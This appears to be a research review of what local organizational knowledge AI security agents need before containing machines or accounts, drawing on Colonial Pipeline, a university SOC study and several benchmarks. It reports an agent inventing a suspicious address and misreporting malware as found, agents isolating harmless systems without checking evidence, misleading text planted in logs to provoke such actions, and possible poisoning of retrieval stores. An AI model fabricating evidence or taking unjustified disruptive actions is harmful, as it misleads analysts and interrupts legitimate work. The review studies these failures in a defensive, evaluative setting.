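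An agent that doesn't know who the risk taker is may take down a server it has no authority to touch, or send an urgent request to somebody who has changed jobs. The organization chart may list the formal owner, but someone else may be able to approve a shutdown at night. Changes can also affect people outside the owner's team. The same study found that firewall changes could cause connection problems for other users when nobody told them about the changes, partly because specialists didn't foresee the effects elsewhere in the network.

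The amount of disruption that leaders will accept is the hardest of the seven to write down. In the laptop example, the threshold of 0.4% is one in 250, so an agent acting on alerts right at the threshold would isolate 249 healthy laptops for every compromised one. This breaks even on the invented figures, but employees would be furious well before that point, and managers would probably switch the agent off. The $200 figure for C was arguably too low because it left out employees' patience, but nobody has a dollar figure for that, and people learn its limits by working in the organization.

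Organizations reveal some of their tolerance for false positives through the tools they choose. One of the rule writers whom Vermeer and colleagues interviewed would accept a rule with about 50% false positives if the threat was severe enough. That rule would only raise alerts, so a mistake would waste an analyst's time rather than stop a customer's business, as it does when the system blocks traffic. Interviewees who had run blocking systems considered preventing false positives the most important part of managing the rules. One government organization had recently given up automatic blocking, partly for this reason. A shipping company kept it, but could switch individual rules from blocking to alerting when they caused trouble.

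An outsider could learn from these choices roughly where each organization draws the line. Leaders could also state part of it in advance, for instance by limiting how many laptops an agent may isolate in a day. They may be less able to say how they would react to an unfamiliar case, which is why the table lists this knowledge as collective.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule compares isolating a machine with doing nothing, but there is often an option in between. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) tests agents that can either shut an application down or restrict its connections. The outside party that designed the network's functions supplied an availability rating from 1 to 5 for each class of machine. An agent loses the full rating for shutting an application down and half for restricting its connections. The half penalty is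 a stated assumption. It seems reasonable for a machine that mostly serves people inside the company, but a mail server that can't reach the outside world has lost much more than half its use.

When there are several options, the analyst should choose the one with the largest pD − C. Suppose the firewall can block all of the payment server's traffic except what it needs to process payments. This partial measure costs $40,000 and averts $600,000 of damage if the server is compromised. (These figures are also invented.) Its threshold is about 7%, so it is worthwhile at p = 10%, when full isolation is not. It also raises the threshold for choosing full isolation from 40% to 90%, because isolating the server completely would avert only another $400,000 of damage for another $360,000 of interruption. The partial measure is possible only if somebody knows which connections the payments need.

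The rule also counts the whole interruption as an effect of containment. But staff will probably have to take a compromised server offline anyway to clean it, so isolating it now adds little interruption. If we ignore that small addition, containment adds an interruption only when the alert is false, and the threshold becomes C/(C + D). This makes almost no difference for the laptop, but it lowers the payment server's threshold from 40% to about 29%.

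A third omission is that p changes as evidence comes in. Waiting for an answer may therefore be better than acting now or never acting, though waiting also has a downside.

Finally, some harms have no agreed price. The analysts whom Cho and colleagues interviewed would not simply disconnect a safety-critical hospital device to stop ransomware, and they seem unlikely to put a dollar value on the patient. An organization can handle such cases with a fixed limit, such as never disconnecting a device in use on a patient unless clinical staff agree. The agent then needs to know which devices the limit covers, which again depends on what each system does.

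### The Colonial Pipeline shutdown

In May 2021 a control-room supervisor at Colonial Pipeline had to decide whether to shut down a pipeline that carried nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. According to *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (2021), which the company's chief executive gave to a House committee a month later, an employee found a ransom note on the company's IT network just before 5 a.m. on Friday, 7 May, and told the supervisor, who ordered a halt. Staff began the shutdown at about 5:55, and by 6:10 they had confirmed that all 5,500 miles of pipeline had stopped.

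The supervisor didn't need the chief executive's permission. Blount told the committee that any employee, from himself down to field staff, can order a halt if they think the company's systems are in danger. Colonial calls this "stop work authority", and had established it long before the attack for hazards in general. Blount's example of a hazard employees learn to respond to was an extension cord that someone might trip over. The authority did not cover paying the ransom. Blount himself decided to pay the $4.4 million, and the company's response plan had no guidance on that decision.

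The company halted the pipeline because the attackers might reach the separate network that controls it, if they hadn't already. Nobody yet knew where the attack had started or how far it had spread. The day before his House appearance, Blount told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that if there was a "one percent chance" that the control network was compromised, it was worth shutting the pipeline down (*Threats to Critical Infrastructure*, 2022).

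Taken literally, that is a threshold of p* = 1%, which means D was at least a hundred times C. Blount gave no figure for either, and he was defending the decision afterwards, so the number is better read as his view that a compromised control network was far worse than a stopped pipeline. His statement also isn't evidence of what the supervisor was thinking at five in the morning.

The interruption certainly disrupted fuel supplies. Colonial did not begin returning all its lines to service until the evening of 12 May, and a senator said nearly 16,000 filling stations were without fuel. Blount said his concern on the first day was for ambulances and first responders. Either choice could therefore have harmed people, and there was no agreed measure of how serious each harm would be.

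By the time of the hearings, investigators had found no evidence that the attackers had reached the control network. The shutdown could still have been the right decision, because the supervisor had to act on what the company knew that morning. The order to stop also didn't cause the whole outage. Blount told the senators that the company had to restore critical IT systems before it could safely restart the pipeline, and the attackers had encrypted some of its IT systems. Some interruption would probably have come anyway, so the C of the supervisor's decision was smaller than five days without the pipeline.

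An agent watching Colonial's IT network would have seen ransomware on office computers. To reach the supervisor's decision, it would have needed to know that the attack might spread to the control network, that staff could stop the pipeline safely within minutes, and that a supervisor could order this without asking anyone. People inside the company knew all of this. But asking them would not have revealed how the attackers got in, since it seems nobody knew. The attackers apparently used an old remote-access connection that the company hadn't meant to keep in use, and the Senate transcript records Blount saying that penetration tests had missed it.

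One piece of unwritten knowledge, how to run a pipeline by hand, did lessen the effects of the shutdown. Colonial ran small portions of the pipeline manually to ease the shortage. Blount said this was possible because the company still employed a few people from the generation that had operated pipelines that way, many of whom had retired or were about to.

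## What happens when an agent works without this knowledge?

An agent that lacks local facts can gather evidence well, but it often misjudges what the evidence means and what to do about it. The most detailed support for this comes from the university SOC where Banstola and colleagues deployed their read-only agent. They could compare the agent's draft for each ticket with the report an analyst finally signed.

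### Fourteen months in a university SOC

Two doctoral students joined the SOC as entry-level analysts, went through its training, and worked regular shifts for about fourteen months. At any time the SOC had 10 to 20 student analysts, two full-time analysts and two managers. The two doctoral students kept field notes, built the agent, and used it on their own tickets until they were comfortable relying on it. For the last four months they offered it, for voluntary use, to other analysts whom the managers considered experienced.

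Banstola and colleagues studied 108 tickets that six analysts ran through an agent between 29 April and 31 July 2026. The agent made the same lookups an analyst makes on an ordinary ticket, then drafted a report with a verdict and a recommended action. The analyst then filed a closing report and took responsibility for it. Two researchers coded the differences between the draft and the closing report, and they agreed on 99% of the coding decisions for the 78 tickets they coded independently.

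In the first four weeks, analysts ran only three tickets through the agent, and one analyst insisted on repeating its lookups by hand. The researchers then had the agent attach a screenshot of the pages it consulted, as analysts do in their own reports. Its reasoning stayed the same, but analysts could now confirm a fact at a glance. They ran another 105 tickets through the agent, and in the busiest week they used it on 65% of the SOC's tickets.

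### What the analysts kept

Analysts kept some or all of the draft's text on 98 of the 108 tickets (91%). They kept its verdict on 72 (67%). They kept its recommended action on 74 (69%), and on the other 34 they deleted the action and closed the ticket without one. Banstola and colleagues found no ticket where an analyst added an action or chose a stronger one.

Analysts who deleted the recommended action kept almost as much of the remaining text as those who accepted it, so they seem to have trusted the investigation and rejected only the recommendation.

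The 69% makes the advice look better than it was. On 38 of the 74 tickets the agent had found the activity benign and had no action to propose. On the 70 tickets with a verdict of uncertain or malicious, analysts deleted the action almost half the time. The study's counts fit together like this:

| Agent's verdict | Tickets | Analyst closed as benign | Analyst closed as uncertain | Analyst closed as malicious | Analyst deleted the action |
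|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 26 | 12 | 2 | 24 |
| Malicious | 30 | 7 | 1 | 22 | 10 |

Analysts moved the verdict toward benign on about a third of all tickets, and toward malicious on only two.

Some of the 34 deleted actions were only suggestions to investigate further, so not all of them were needless containments. But if the agent had isolated or blocked something after each of its 30 malicious verdicts, analysts would have considered ten of those actions unjustified or unnecessary. They chose a milder verdict on eight of those ten tickets, and on the other two the threat had already been dealt with.

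### The tunnel alerts

Fifteen of the 26 tickets that moved from uncertain to benign were the Cloudflare tunnel alerts, which the analysts knew were ordinary at this university. Banstola and colleagues reprint one of these alerts. Its author notes that a known hacking group has used such tunnels, says the cause of this traffic is unclear, and asks the SOC to confirm whether the traffic is expected. The agent couldn't answer that question with its tools.

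Banstola and colleagues call this "a missing prior, not a reasoning failure". A prior is the probability assigned before looking at a case's evidence. Here it would come from the base rate of tunnel alerts at the university. Without that base rate, "uncertain" was a reasonable verdict.

A better reasoner might still have guessed part of the answer. Students at most universities run their own devices, so a model that had identified the organization as a university could have treated tunnels as less suspicious from the start. It would still have had no information on how often these alerts had turned out to be harmless there. The analysts' view may also have been less settled than the counts suggest. In one conversation, an analyst told the agent to "change the report to block trycloudflare", the tunnel service's domain.

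Analysts seldom explained local context to the agent. On 26 tickets, they deleted its stated uncertainty and closed the ticket as benign, but they supplied context in the conversation on only three. One analyst told it that everything ending in the university's own domain was not malicious. That rule would prevent many false alarms, but it is too broad because it would also cover a university server that an intruder had taken over.

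### Outright conflicts and missing names

The agent judged seven tickets malicious that the analyst judged benign. Banstola and colleagues consider one of these a clear mistake by the agent. A Windows machine had contacted a harmless website that shows visitors their public IP address. This triggered an alert because some password-stealing malware uses such sites, and the alert linked to a page about one example of that malware. The agent reported the malware as if it had found it on the machine, although it had also written in its draft that it found no matching activity there.

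The other six were judgement calls. Five depended on how much weight to give an address's clean reputation when a signature flagged its traffic as malicious. In four of those five, the incoming traffic came from large cloud providers' addresses, and the firewall had already dropped it. The agent called the traffic malicious, but the analysts called it benign because nothing had got through.

In these four cases, the agent and the analyst may have agreed about what happened. An attack that the firewall stops is still an attempted attack, but it leaves the analyst with nothing to do. If "benign" in this SOC partly means "needs no more work", the agent misunderstood a local convention that somebody could have explained in a sentence.

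On 12 tickets, the agent's tools returned nothing when it tried to identify a device, a user or the contents of traffic, and the analyst filled in the answer by hand. Some empty results may have come from poor searches. In one conversation, an analyst pointed out that the agent found nothing because it had searched only one type of log. In other cases, the record may have been somewhere the agent couldn't reach.

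The agent also invented evidence once. It named as suspicious a tunnel address that did not appear in the alert or in any search result. An analyst discovered this by asking where the address had come from.

### How far to trust the analysts' verdicts

The study had no confirmed answers to compare verdicts with, and the analysts read the agent's draft before deciding, so their verdicts are not an independent check on it. If the agent and the analyst both missed a real intrusion, it would be counted among the 38 tickets where both chose benign. The tunnel tickets have a similar weakness, since an intruder's tunnel would have set off the same alert as a student's. The analysts were probably right about most of the fifteen tunnel tickets, but knowing what is common there couldn't prove that any particular tunnel was harmless.

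Analysts also chose which tickets to give the agent, and may have handled the strange ones themselves. Three of the six analysts account for 100 of the 108 tickets. The researchers changed the agent during the study. Some analysts wrote their own instructions for it and kept more of the resulting drafts. The exact percentages therefore probably won't carry over to another SOC.

Finally, the models were small. Banstola and colleagues ran everything on one machine in the SOC to keep sensitive data inside the university, mostly using GLM-4.7-Flash, a model with 30 billion parameters. A stronger model would probably have made fewer mistakes, but it would still have made some of the kinds of error they describe. The last column of this table is inferred from their descriptions and has not been tested.

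| Problem | Tickets | Would a stronger model remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Treating a reference link as evidence | 1 | Very likely |
| Inventing a suspicious address | 1 | Very likely |
| Using a tool incorrectly | 2 | Very likely |
| Leaving parts of its instructions in the report | 5 | Very likely |
| Weighing a clean reputation differently from the analysts | 5 | Only in part, unless somebody explains the convention |
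| Proposing an action that was no longer needed | 2 | If a record shows that the threat has been dealt with |
| Failing to identify a device, user or traffic contents | 12 | Only if the agent can reach the record |
| Not knowing that tunnels are ordinary | 15 | Only in part, by guessing |

The four problems that a stronger model would very likely remove affected nine tickets at most. The tunnels alone affected fifteen.

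A test by Amazon Web Services (AWS) gives some idea of how a stronger model performs when the evidence is available. In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) replayed variations of real incidents in cloud accounts and gave an agent based on a leading model 794 cases to investigate. Of these, 475 were attacks and 319 were harmless activity that looked suspicious, such as unusual administrative work or files that somebody had made public on purpose. The researchers designed each harmless case so that an investigation would reveal clear evidence that the activity was harmless.

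In a test that required no unwritten local knowledge, the leading model recognized 97.1% of the attacks but still raised many false alarms, dismissing only 73.4% of the harmless cases. The second figure may be slightly too high, because the results for the separate types of case combine to about 69%. The model did worst on alerts about malicious files, where it dismissed fewer than half of the harmless cases. It could read only the cloud account's activity log, which doesn't record what happens inside a machine, and a better model would have the same limitation.

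Begimher and colleagues estimate that human analysts dismiss 70–80% of false alarms, based on operational records rather than the same cases. They weight detection nine times as heavily as dismissing false alarms, partly because a false alarm wastes an analyst's time without harming security. That weighting is reasonable for an agent that only reports, but if the agent can isolate machines, a false alarm may interrupt somebody's work before an analyst has seen it.

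### Agents with the power to contain

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four models that could take containment actions in a simulation. In each episode, an attacker sends a phishing email, uses a stolen password, moves to other machines, and tries to steal data. The agent has 15 steps in which it can read logs, emails and alerts, isolate machines, block domains, reset users' accounts, and submit a report. Barnes ran 40 episodes with each model and scored the agent's actions, ignoring the claims in its report.

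| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong containment | Average step of first containment | Containments made after checking trusted evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 4.1 | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 9.0 | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 8.6 | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 10.6 | 39.2% |

The 82.5% is the share of episodes in which GPT-5.2 took at least one wrong action, not the share of its actions that were wrong. All four models took roughly three wrong actions for every seven correct ones. When they acted, they identified the real threat, but they often took containment actions against something harmless as well.

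Claude Sonnet 4.5 looks the most careful partly because it contained nothing in 15 of its 40 episodes. It made at least one wrong containment in 18 (72%) of the 25 episodes where it acted. Every episode included a real attack, so doing nothing was also a mistake, but the scoring didn't penalize it.

These models date from around the end of 2025, and newer ones may do better. Barnes also planted misleading text in the emails and logs to provoke wrong actions. The agents' instructions listed every containment tool with usage examples, which may have encouraged the agents to act.

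OpenSec mostly measures whether an agent checks before it acts. The agents could have looked up trusted evidence about their targets, but all except DeepSeek 3.2 acted without it more often than not. DeepSeek 3.2 looked first slightly more than half the time. Giving an agent the right local knowledge also won't help if it isolates the machine before reading it.

Canale comes closer to testing the effect of missing knowledge. In his simulated technology company, a model normally receives a few recorded facts about the person behind an alert, such as their role, team, usual hours and whether they are on call. When he removed these facts from the input of one small model, it dismissed more real attacks. The share that survived its triage fell from 30% to 21%, while the number of false alarms stayed the same.

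This is the opposite of what happened at the university, where the missing base rate made the agent too suspicious. The difference may come from how each agent handled uncertainty. Canale's instructions told the model that legitimate activity often looks suspicious, so when it lacked facts about a person, it may have assumed that emergency access was legitimate. The university agent left doubtful cases open and recommended acting on them. If this explanation is right, missing knowledge can lead to either needless containment or a missed intrusion, depending on what the agent assumes when unsure.

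Canale also simulated what happens when the model's verdicts trigger containment without a human. He compared this with a human reviewing every alert, on a two-day run with 73 attacks:

| | Human reviews every alert | Automatic containment |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to contain | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Human reviews per day | 76 | 6 |

The automatic system was faster but contained only about half as many attacks, largely because the model closed alerts about real attacks. It took 16 containment actions a day, two of which targeted harmless activity, such as an engineer dealing with an outage. Requiring the model to be 95% confident instead of 80% only reduced the wrong actions to 1.3 out of 14 a day. The simulated company had unusually complete logs and records of who owned what, so these results may be optimistic.

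An agent may also do too little after a real intrusion. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen et al., 2026) gave 23 models copies of the disks of ten compromised cloud machines, along with the alerts, and asked for a plan to clean up each one. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, averaging 72.4% across finding the problems and planning the repairs. No model did both completely for any machine. All ten machines had been compromised, so the test doesn't measure how often these models would disrupt a healthy one.

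### Mistaken containment outside simulations

Documented cases of a security agent based on a language model wrongly taking a real service offline are hard to find. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) gives an invented example in which an agent sees a server renaming files in bulk, as ransomware would. The agent isolates the server, ends users' sessions, and freezes an account that the service depends on. But the renaming was part of a migration the organization had approved, and the agent has interrupted a service for customers. The example is plausible, and one team could easily forget to tell another about a migration, but it isn't evidence of how often this happens.

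Outages linked to AI do not necessarily come from containment. *'A failure of implementation': AI played a key role in some outages* (Forlini, 2026) traces some of the failures of November 2026 to security patches that went wrong as IT teams rushed to fix weaknesses AI had uncovered. But companies have little reason to publicize an agent's mistakes, so the shortage of public cases is weak evidence that such mistakes are rare.

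In one well-documented case, software simpler than an agent carried out automatic containment by mistake. In April 2025 Microsoft introduced a feature in Entra ID, its login service, to respond to leaked passwords. According to Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts*, the feature wrongly flagged legitimate users as high risk and locked accounts at numerous organizations. Microsoft blamed internal errors in how it logged tokens, the digital passes that keep a user signed in. In Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025), an administrator describes finding their own account blocked on a Saturday morning.

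A fault at Microsoft caused the false alerts, so better knowledge of each customer wouldn't have prevented them, but it might have prevented some of the lockouts. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* reports that the affected accounts had unique passwords, which led many people to suspect a false alarm. Customers could tell Microsoft about the passwords only after it had locked the accounts.

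## Can an agent look the knowledge up?

Retrieval means finding stored documents or records relevant to a case and adding them to the model's input. It is the most obvious way to give an agent local facts. It doesn't require retraining the model, and staff can correct a mistake by editing a record. But it only works for facts that somebody has recorded in a place the agent can reach and in a form the search will find.

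### One alert, step by step

Take the finance workstation that runs the payroll on the last Thursday of the month. Suppose that on such a Thursday an alert reports a large file leaving the company for an outside address. An agent with retrieval might handle this invented case as follows:

1. Identify the machine and the user. The alert contains only a network address. Networks reassign addresses, so the agent looks up which machine held this one at that moment, and who was logged in.
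2. Query the asset inventory. The entry describes a standard workstation that belongs to the finance department.
3. Search the playbooks, the past tickets and the change records, in which staff announce planned work such as upgrades.
4. Rank the results. The search software has already converted each document into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts the alert in the same way and keeps the few documents that come closest.
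5. Place those documents in the model's input, next to the alert. Here they are a playbook for suspected data theft, which advises isolating the machine, and a ticket from last month. In that ticket an analyst closed the same alert as harmless, because the file had gone to the firm that pays out the salaries.
6. Decide. The model compares the two cases and recommends an action.

If the file went to the same firm this month, the old ticket is evidence against an intrusion, and the agent will probably leave the machine alone. But if the firm has moved to a new address, the ticket is much less reassuring. None of the results show that the payroll depends on this workstation today, so the agent will assume that an interruption would do little harm and may well isolate the machine.

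### Searching text and following a map

Text search finds passages that resemble the query. A structured map stores machines, accounts and services as points, with links for relations such as "runs on" or "may log in to". The difference matters most for dependencies. One document might mention that a small switch connects a server room, another that the order database runs in that room, and a third that the web shop needs the database. A text search for the switch will probably find only the first document. With the map, a program can follow links from the switch to the web shop in three steps, even though no document mentions both.

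*Consistent and Compatible Modelling of Cyber Intrusions and Incident Response* (2025) connects playbooks to a map of this kind, so that staff can see how a response would affect operations. Roy and Singh (2026), in *AgentSOC*, go further and build a whole agent around one. Their store holds the asset inventory, the network layout, who has access to what, and estimates of business impact. A language model proposes several explanations for an alert. A second program checks each explanation against the map and discards those that the map rules out. A third ranks the possible actions by a score:

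score = 0.7 × containment value − 0.3 × business impact

An organization can change the two weights to suit its tolerance for risk. The design sends actions with a high expected impact to an analyst and lets the agent carry out the others.

Roy and Singh work through one case, in which an intruder uses a finance employee's stolen password and moves toward a database server that the employee has never used. The ranking came out like this:

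| Action | Containment value | Business impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the workstation | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.599 |
| Disable the account | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.498 |
| Only monitor | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.105 |

The recommendation to isolate depends on that impact value of 0.15. If somebody had recorded that the payroll ran on this workstation and raised the impact to 0.5, isolation would score 0.494, slightly below disabling the account. Even at an impact of 1, isolation would score 0.344, still above monitoring. So if the scale ends at 1, no fact about the business could make monitoring score highest, and the separate rule about high-impact actions would have to handle any case where waiting is better. The formula also omits the probability that the alert is real.

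The check against the map treats whatever the map doesn't contain as false, which database designers call a closed-world assumption. The language model had offered a harmless explanation, a misconfiguration, with a confidence of 0.21. The checking program rejected it outright because the map held no service or task associated with that employee. The conclusion was correct in the worked case, since Roy and Singh had set it up as an attack. But the same rule would wrongly reject a harmless explanation if the employee's manager had asked for figures from that database an hour earlier.

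The proof of concept doesn't show how often such errors would happen, because Roy and Singh don't report how often the system chooses the right action. It used a sample of 5,000 login events from Los Alamos National Laboratory and an artificial map with 50 nodes. The impact scores came from rules of thumb, and the agent's actions were dry runs. The whole process took about half a second, nearly all of it spent waiting for the language model. This is decent evidence that the parts work together and run fast enough.

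### How much a missing record proves

When an agent searches for an innocent explanation and finds none, the alert should look somewhat more suspicious. How much more depends on how complete the records are.

Take the payment server at month end, where an alert had a 10% chance of being real and isolation was worthwhile above 40%. Suppose that every harmless alert of this kind comes from approved maintenance, that staff record a share r of that maintenance, and that intruders never file a change record. If the agent finds no record, the probability of an intrusion becomes

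p = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − r))

| Share of maintenance that staff record (r) | Probability of an intrusion if the agent finds no record | Isolate the server? |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | No |
| 30% | 14% | No |
| 83% | 40% | Break-even |
| 95% | 69% | Yes |
| 100% | 100% | Yes |

The closed-world assumption corresponds to the last row. If an agent makes this assumption in an organization that records 30% of its maintenance, it will isolate the server believing that an intrusion is certain, when the chance is 14%. So before relying on retrieval, an organization needs to know roughly how much its staff write down.

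### What playbooks contain, and whether people follow them

Playbooks ought to be the most useful documents for containment, since they describe what to do. Schlette, Empl and colleagues (2024), in *Do You Play It by the Books?*, examined what is in them. An earlier version of the study appears in the dissertation by Schlette, *Collaborative Security with Cyber Threat Intelligence*, and the figures below come from that version. It covers 1,221 playbooks that software vendors and other bodies have made available, a questionnaire with 147 participants, and nine interviews. (*Operationalizing Cybersecurity Knowledge* (2025) puts the final number of playbooks at 1,217.)

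The shared playbooks include little about containment. Only 5.5% of their 16,821 steps are countermeasures, such as blocking an address or resetting an account. The other steps look up information, handle tickets, reformat data or control the order of the steps. The playbooks also leave out local facts, partly because organizations don't want to publish them. One interviewee said that such playbooks never fit the organization because they are either too generic or too specific to certain products. About 40% of respondents used playbooks from outside their organization, and all of these respondents had modified them.

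Organizations' own playbooks are closer to what an agent needs, but an organization may not have many. The average was 24.5 per organization and the median only 9. Most were plain text, which *Requirements for Playbook-Assisted Cyber Incident Response, Reporting and Automation* (2024) describes as a serious limit on automation. Language models can read text, so this is probably less of a problem for them than it was for older software. The playbooks' lack of detail is harder to fix because it is often intentional. Schlette and colleagues found that organizations keep playbooks abstract so they can reuse them and leave their staff some flexibility.

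The study can't settle whether responders follow their playbooks, because it relies on what people said about their own workplaces and the researchers observed no incidents. The researchers conclude that organizations do "play it by the books", while each decides for itself what the books contain. However, the interviews by Cho and colleagues show that analysts may depart from procedure.

Schlette's interviews also suggest that some organizations depart from their routine when an attack hits a business-critical system or account. They switch to a special procedure or handle the incident "off-process", and one has a crisis mode with its own team. An agent that retrieves the ordinary playbook in such a case will find a relevant, up-to-date document that the staff would not be following.

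### Six months of filling a store

*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes what it took to build a retrieval system in one company. Two doctoral students spent six months in a multinational's SOC, where everyone worked remotely. The 18 participants included the SOC director and the chief information security officer. The students first handled alerts themselves, then built three tools with the analysts.

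One tool wrote queries for the company's log system, which used the vendor's own query language. An analyst described in plain words what to look for. The tool retrieved the three most similar stored examples, and a language model used them to write the query.

At first the store held examples from the vendor's website and only one that the researchers had written, from their own investigation of a failed-login alert. Queries that didn't draw on the researchers' example were noticeably worse, and the analysts complained. The analysts had similar trouble with the vendor's AI query builder, because the vendor couldn't see many of the company's internal logs. The new tool also couldn't take in the details of an alert, so the model used generic or invented values instead.

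The researchers added a box for pasting in logs and asked the analysts for examples from their own work. The analysts were willing but busy. *Non-Disruptive Disruption*, a workshop paper by Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues about the same fieldwork, explains that the request disrupted the analysts' work because it required them to document largely tacit procedures. The analysts prioritized the examples only after the SOC director heard about the delay and required them. Analysts then used the tool more often and found it less disruptive. A month after the researchers left, two of the three analysts they asked said the tools were still in use.

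The researchers evaluated their own tools and didn't measure how many queries were correct. They also changed several things at once, so the later improvement may have come as much from the box for logs as from the analysts' examples. The early comparison is more convincing because it used the same tool and model and changed only the examples. Still, a good query only helps an agent find evidence, and the agent also needs to know which machines the company can do without for a day.

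The second tool drafted root-cause analyses, which explain how an incident happened. The researchers wanted to give it past reports as examples of format and reasoning, but found very few. Staff wrote formal reports only for severe or escalated incidents, and otherwise documented causes informally or not at all. An agent searching this company's files would therefore find hardly any explanations of ordinary decisions. As a precaution, the researchers required the model to mark missing information as unavailable instead of guessing.

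Lack of permission held back the third tool, which was meant to find machines that had stopped reporting to the security platform and draft an email to each owner. The owners' names were spread across separate databases. The company's AI governance team had approved a model that used data on its own server, but not one that queried internal systems by itself. The researchers proposed safeguards, but the discussions ended without further approval, so analysts kept supplying the data by hand. The governance team had reason to be careful, since a program that can read every internal record would also be useful to an intruder. Still, an agent can't look up knowledge in records it isn't allowed to read, even when those records exist.

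### Can people write it down?

Hahn and colleagues organized their work around a theory by the management scholar Ikujiro Nonaka, who held that organizations create knowledge by repeatedly turning tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge and back. His cycle has four steps, which the query tool illustrates:

- In socialization, people pick up tacit knowledge from each other by working together, as the researchers did on the alert queue.
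- In externalization, they put it into words or pictures. Here the analysts wrote down their investigation steps and queries.
- In combination, they merge the new documents with existing ones. The store did this, and the language model went further by generating new queries from old examples.
- In internalization, people use the result until it becomes part of how they work.

An agent that only retrieves documents takes part in the third step and depends on someone else having done the first two. In this company, externalization was the slow part.

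Critics also find the theory weakest on externalization. Cho and colleagues write that Nonaka's model doesn't explain the two most important conversions, externalization and internalization, well, and that it is too general for companies to apply easily. The psychologist Robert Sternberg and his colleagues make a more basic objection. They regard tacit knowledge as knowing how to do something, and argue that instructions can't pass it on to a person who has never done it. The emergency nurses' mistaken explanations suggest that an expert may also sincerely write down a procedure different from the one they follow.

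The query tool is some evidence against at least the strong form of Sternberg's objection, because written examples transferred something useful to a program with no on-the-job experience. But people had chosen which examples to write, and analysts treated the model's output as provisional until they had checked it.

An agent can look up most of the facts that change containment decisions once someone records them, because facts like "The payroll runs from this workstation on the last Thursday of the month" can be written down in full. A rule such as "Isolate executives' laptops only on strong evidence" loses much of its meaning in writing, because a reader without the writer's experience can't tell what counts as strong.

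A written record can also omit when a fact matters. The operations manager could have written down the earlier attacks on a subnet in a minute, but it helped the investigation that the manager remembered them when a student reported a single web server. A retrieval system has to make that connection by searching, and it often fails to.

### How a lookup fails

An agent can't look up a fact that nobody recorded. Cisoteria's *Beyond the Playbook*, a blog post about research on incident response, describes infected cellular modems in a campus payment system, an incident for which no playbook existed. A search that returns the three closest documents will return three even if all of them are irrelevant, so the agent may not get an empty result when the knowledge is missing. Better signs are low similarity scores, or results that give only general advice and never mention the machine or its owner.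 A database lookup can also come back empty even when the record exists, as in the university SOC. The agent should report where it searched and what it couldn't open, so a person can tell a missing record from a failed search.

Out-of-date records are harder to notice because they look like valid answers. Cho and colleagues note that SOC knowledge bases have known problems with updates, which may discourage some analysts from using them. The records could then become even more outdated, since people who don't read a page won't correct it. One sign of an outdated record is an old date on an entry about something that changes often. A stronger sign is a conflict between the record and what the machine is doing now. If the inventory lists a machine as a test server but the network logs show customers' orders arriving at it, the agent should trust the logs.

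Two records can also contradict each other, for example when two databases name different owners for a server. The agent can notice this only if it retrieves both, but a search may rank one far above the other because its wording is closer to the alert, regardless of which is correct. Querying every source that should hold the fact and comparing the answers is safer. The agent can then check whether the disagreement affects its decision. If one record lists the machine as a test server and the other as a payment server, but the evidence justifies isolating even a payment server, the agent can act without resolving the conflict. If the evidence would justify isolating only a test server, the agent should treat the machine's role as unknown.

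A search can miss the correct record because it doesn't resemble the alert. An alert might read "mass file renaming, possible ransomware", while the change record that explains it is titled "Storage consolidation, phase 2". Embeddings help when two texts express the same idea in different words, but these express different ideas, and only somebody who knows how the consolidation works would connect them. The failure is hard to notice because the search still returns plenty of good documents about ransomware. The agent can partly avoid it by also searching for every change planned within a few days of the alert to the machine, its neighbors and the systems it depends on. Old tickets about the manager's subnet would have named other machines, so a search for the web server alone would have missed them. A map showing that the machines share a subnet would have helped.

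Finally, an intruder may have altered the record. Somebody who has taken over an employee's account can often edit whatever the employee can, and may make an attack look like approved work. The warning signs are in the record's history rather than its text. The record may have been created or changed after the suspicious activity began, or by the account under investigation, and a second system which that account can't edit may contain no matching approval. Intruders can also influence a document store without editing a document. In Hahn's query tool, the logs that analysts pasted in became documents for later searches, and logs can contain text that an outsider chose. Hahn and colleagues didn't test whether anyone could exploit this, and Roy and Singh didn't test their map with false entries. An agent that can take containment actions should at least keep material that outsiders can influence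 apart from records that staff have approved, and never accept it as permission to act or as a reason not to.

### Exceptions the agent has no reason to suspect

A lookup can avoid all of these failures and still lead to the wrong action. Suppose a finance director is abroad negotiating a takeover that only a few people in the company know about. At 3 a.m. the director's account logs in from that country and downloads hundreds of contracts. The agent finds the director's usual location, no travel booking, and a playbook for stolen passwords. These records are current, they agree, and nobody has tampered with them, but none of them shows the takeover. The agent disables the account, and the director loses access to the contracts during the negotiation.

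Nothing in the alert suggested searching for a secret takeover, and all the evidence pointed to a familiar kind of attack. An agent can look for an exception only if it has a reason to, and it has less reason the more closely a case matches a playbook.

A fixed checklist would help with the more ordinary exceptions. Before every containment action, the agent could search for planned work, approved tests, deadlines that day, systems that depend on the target, and the person who can approve an interruption. It would then find recorded exceptions of these kinds without first having a reason to look for them. Software can run these searches quickly, but each one adds documents that the model has to read and evaluate.

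More capable models can extend the list themselves. A good model might reason that a finance workstation could be running payroll at the end of the month, even if no document mentions it, and check the department's calendar. If the payroll run isn't there, the model has only a plausible guess that someone in the finance department would need to confirm.

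## Can an agent learn the knowledge from what analysts do?

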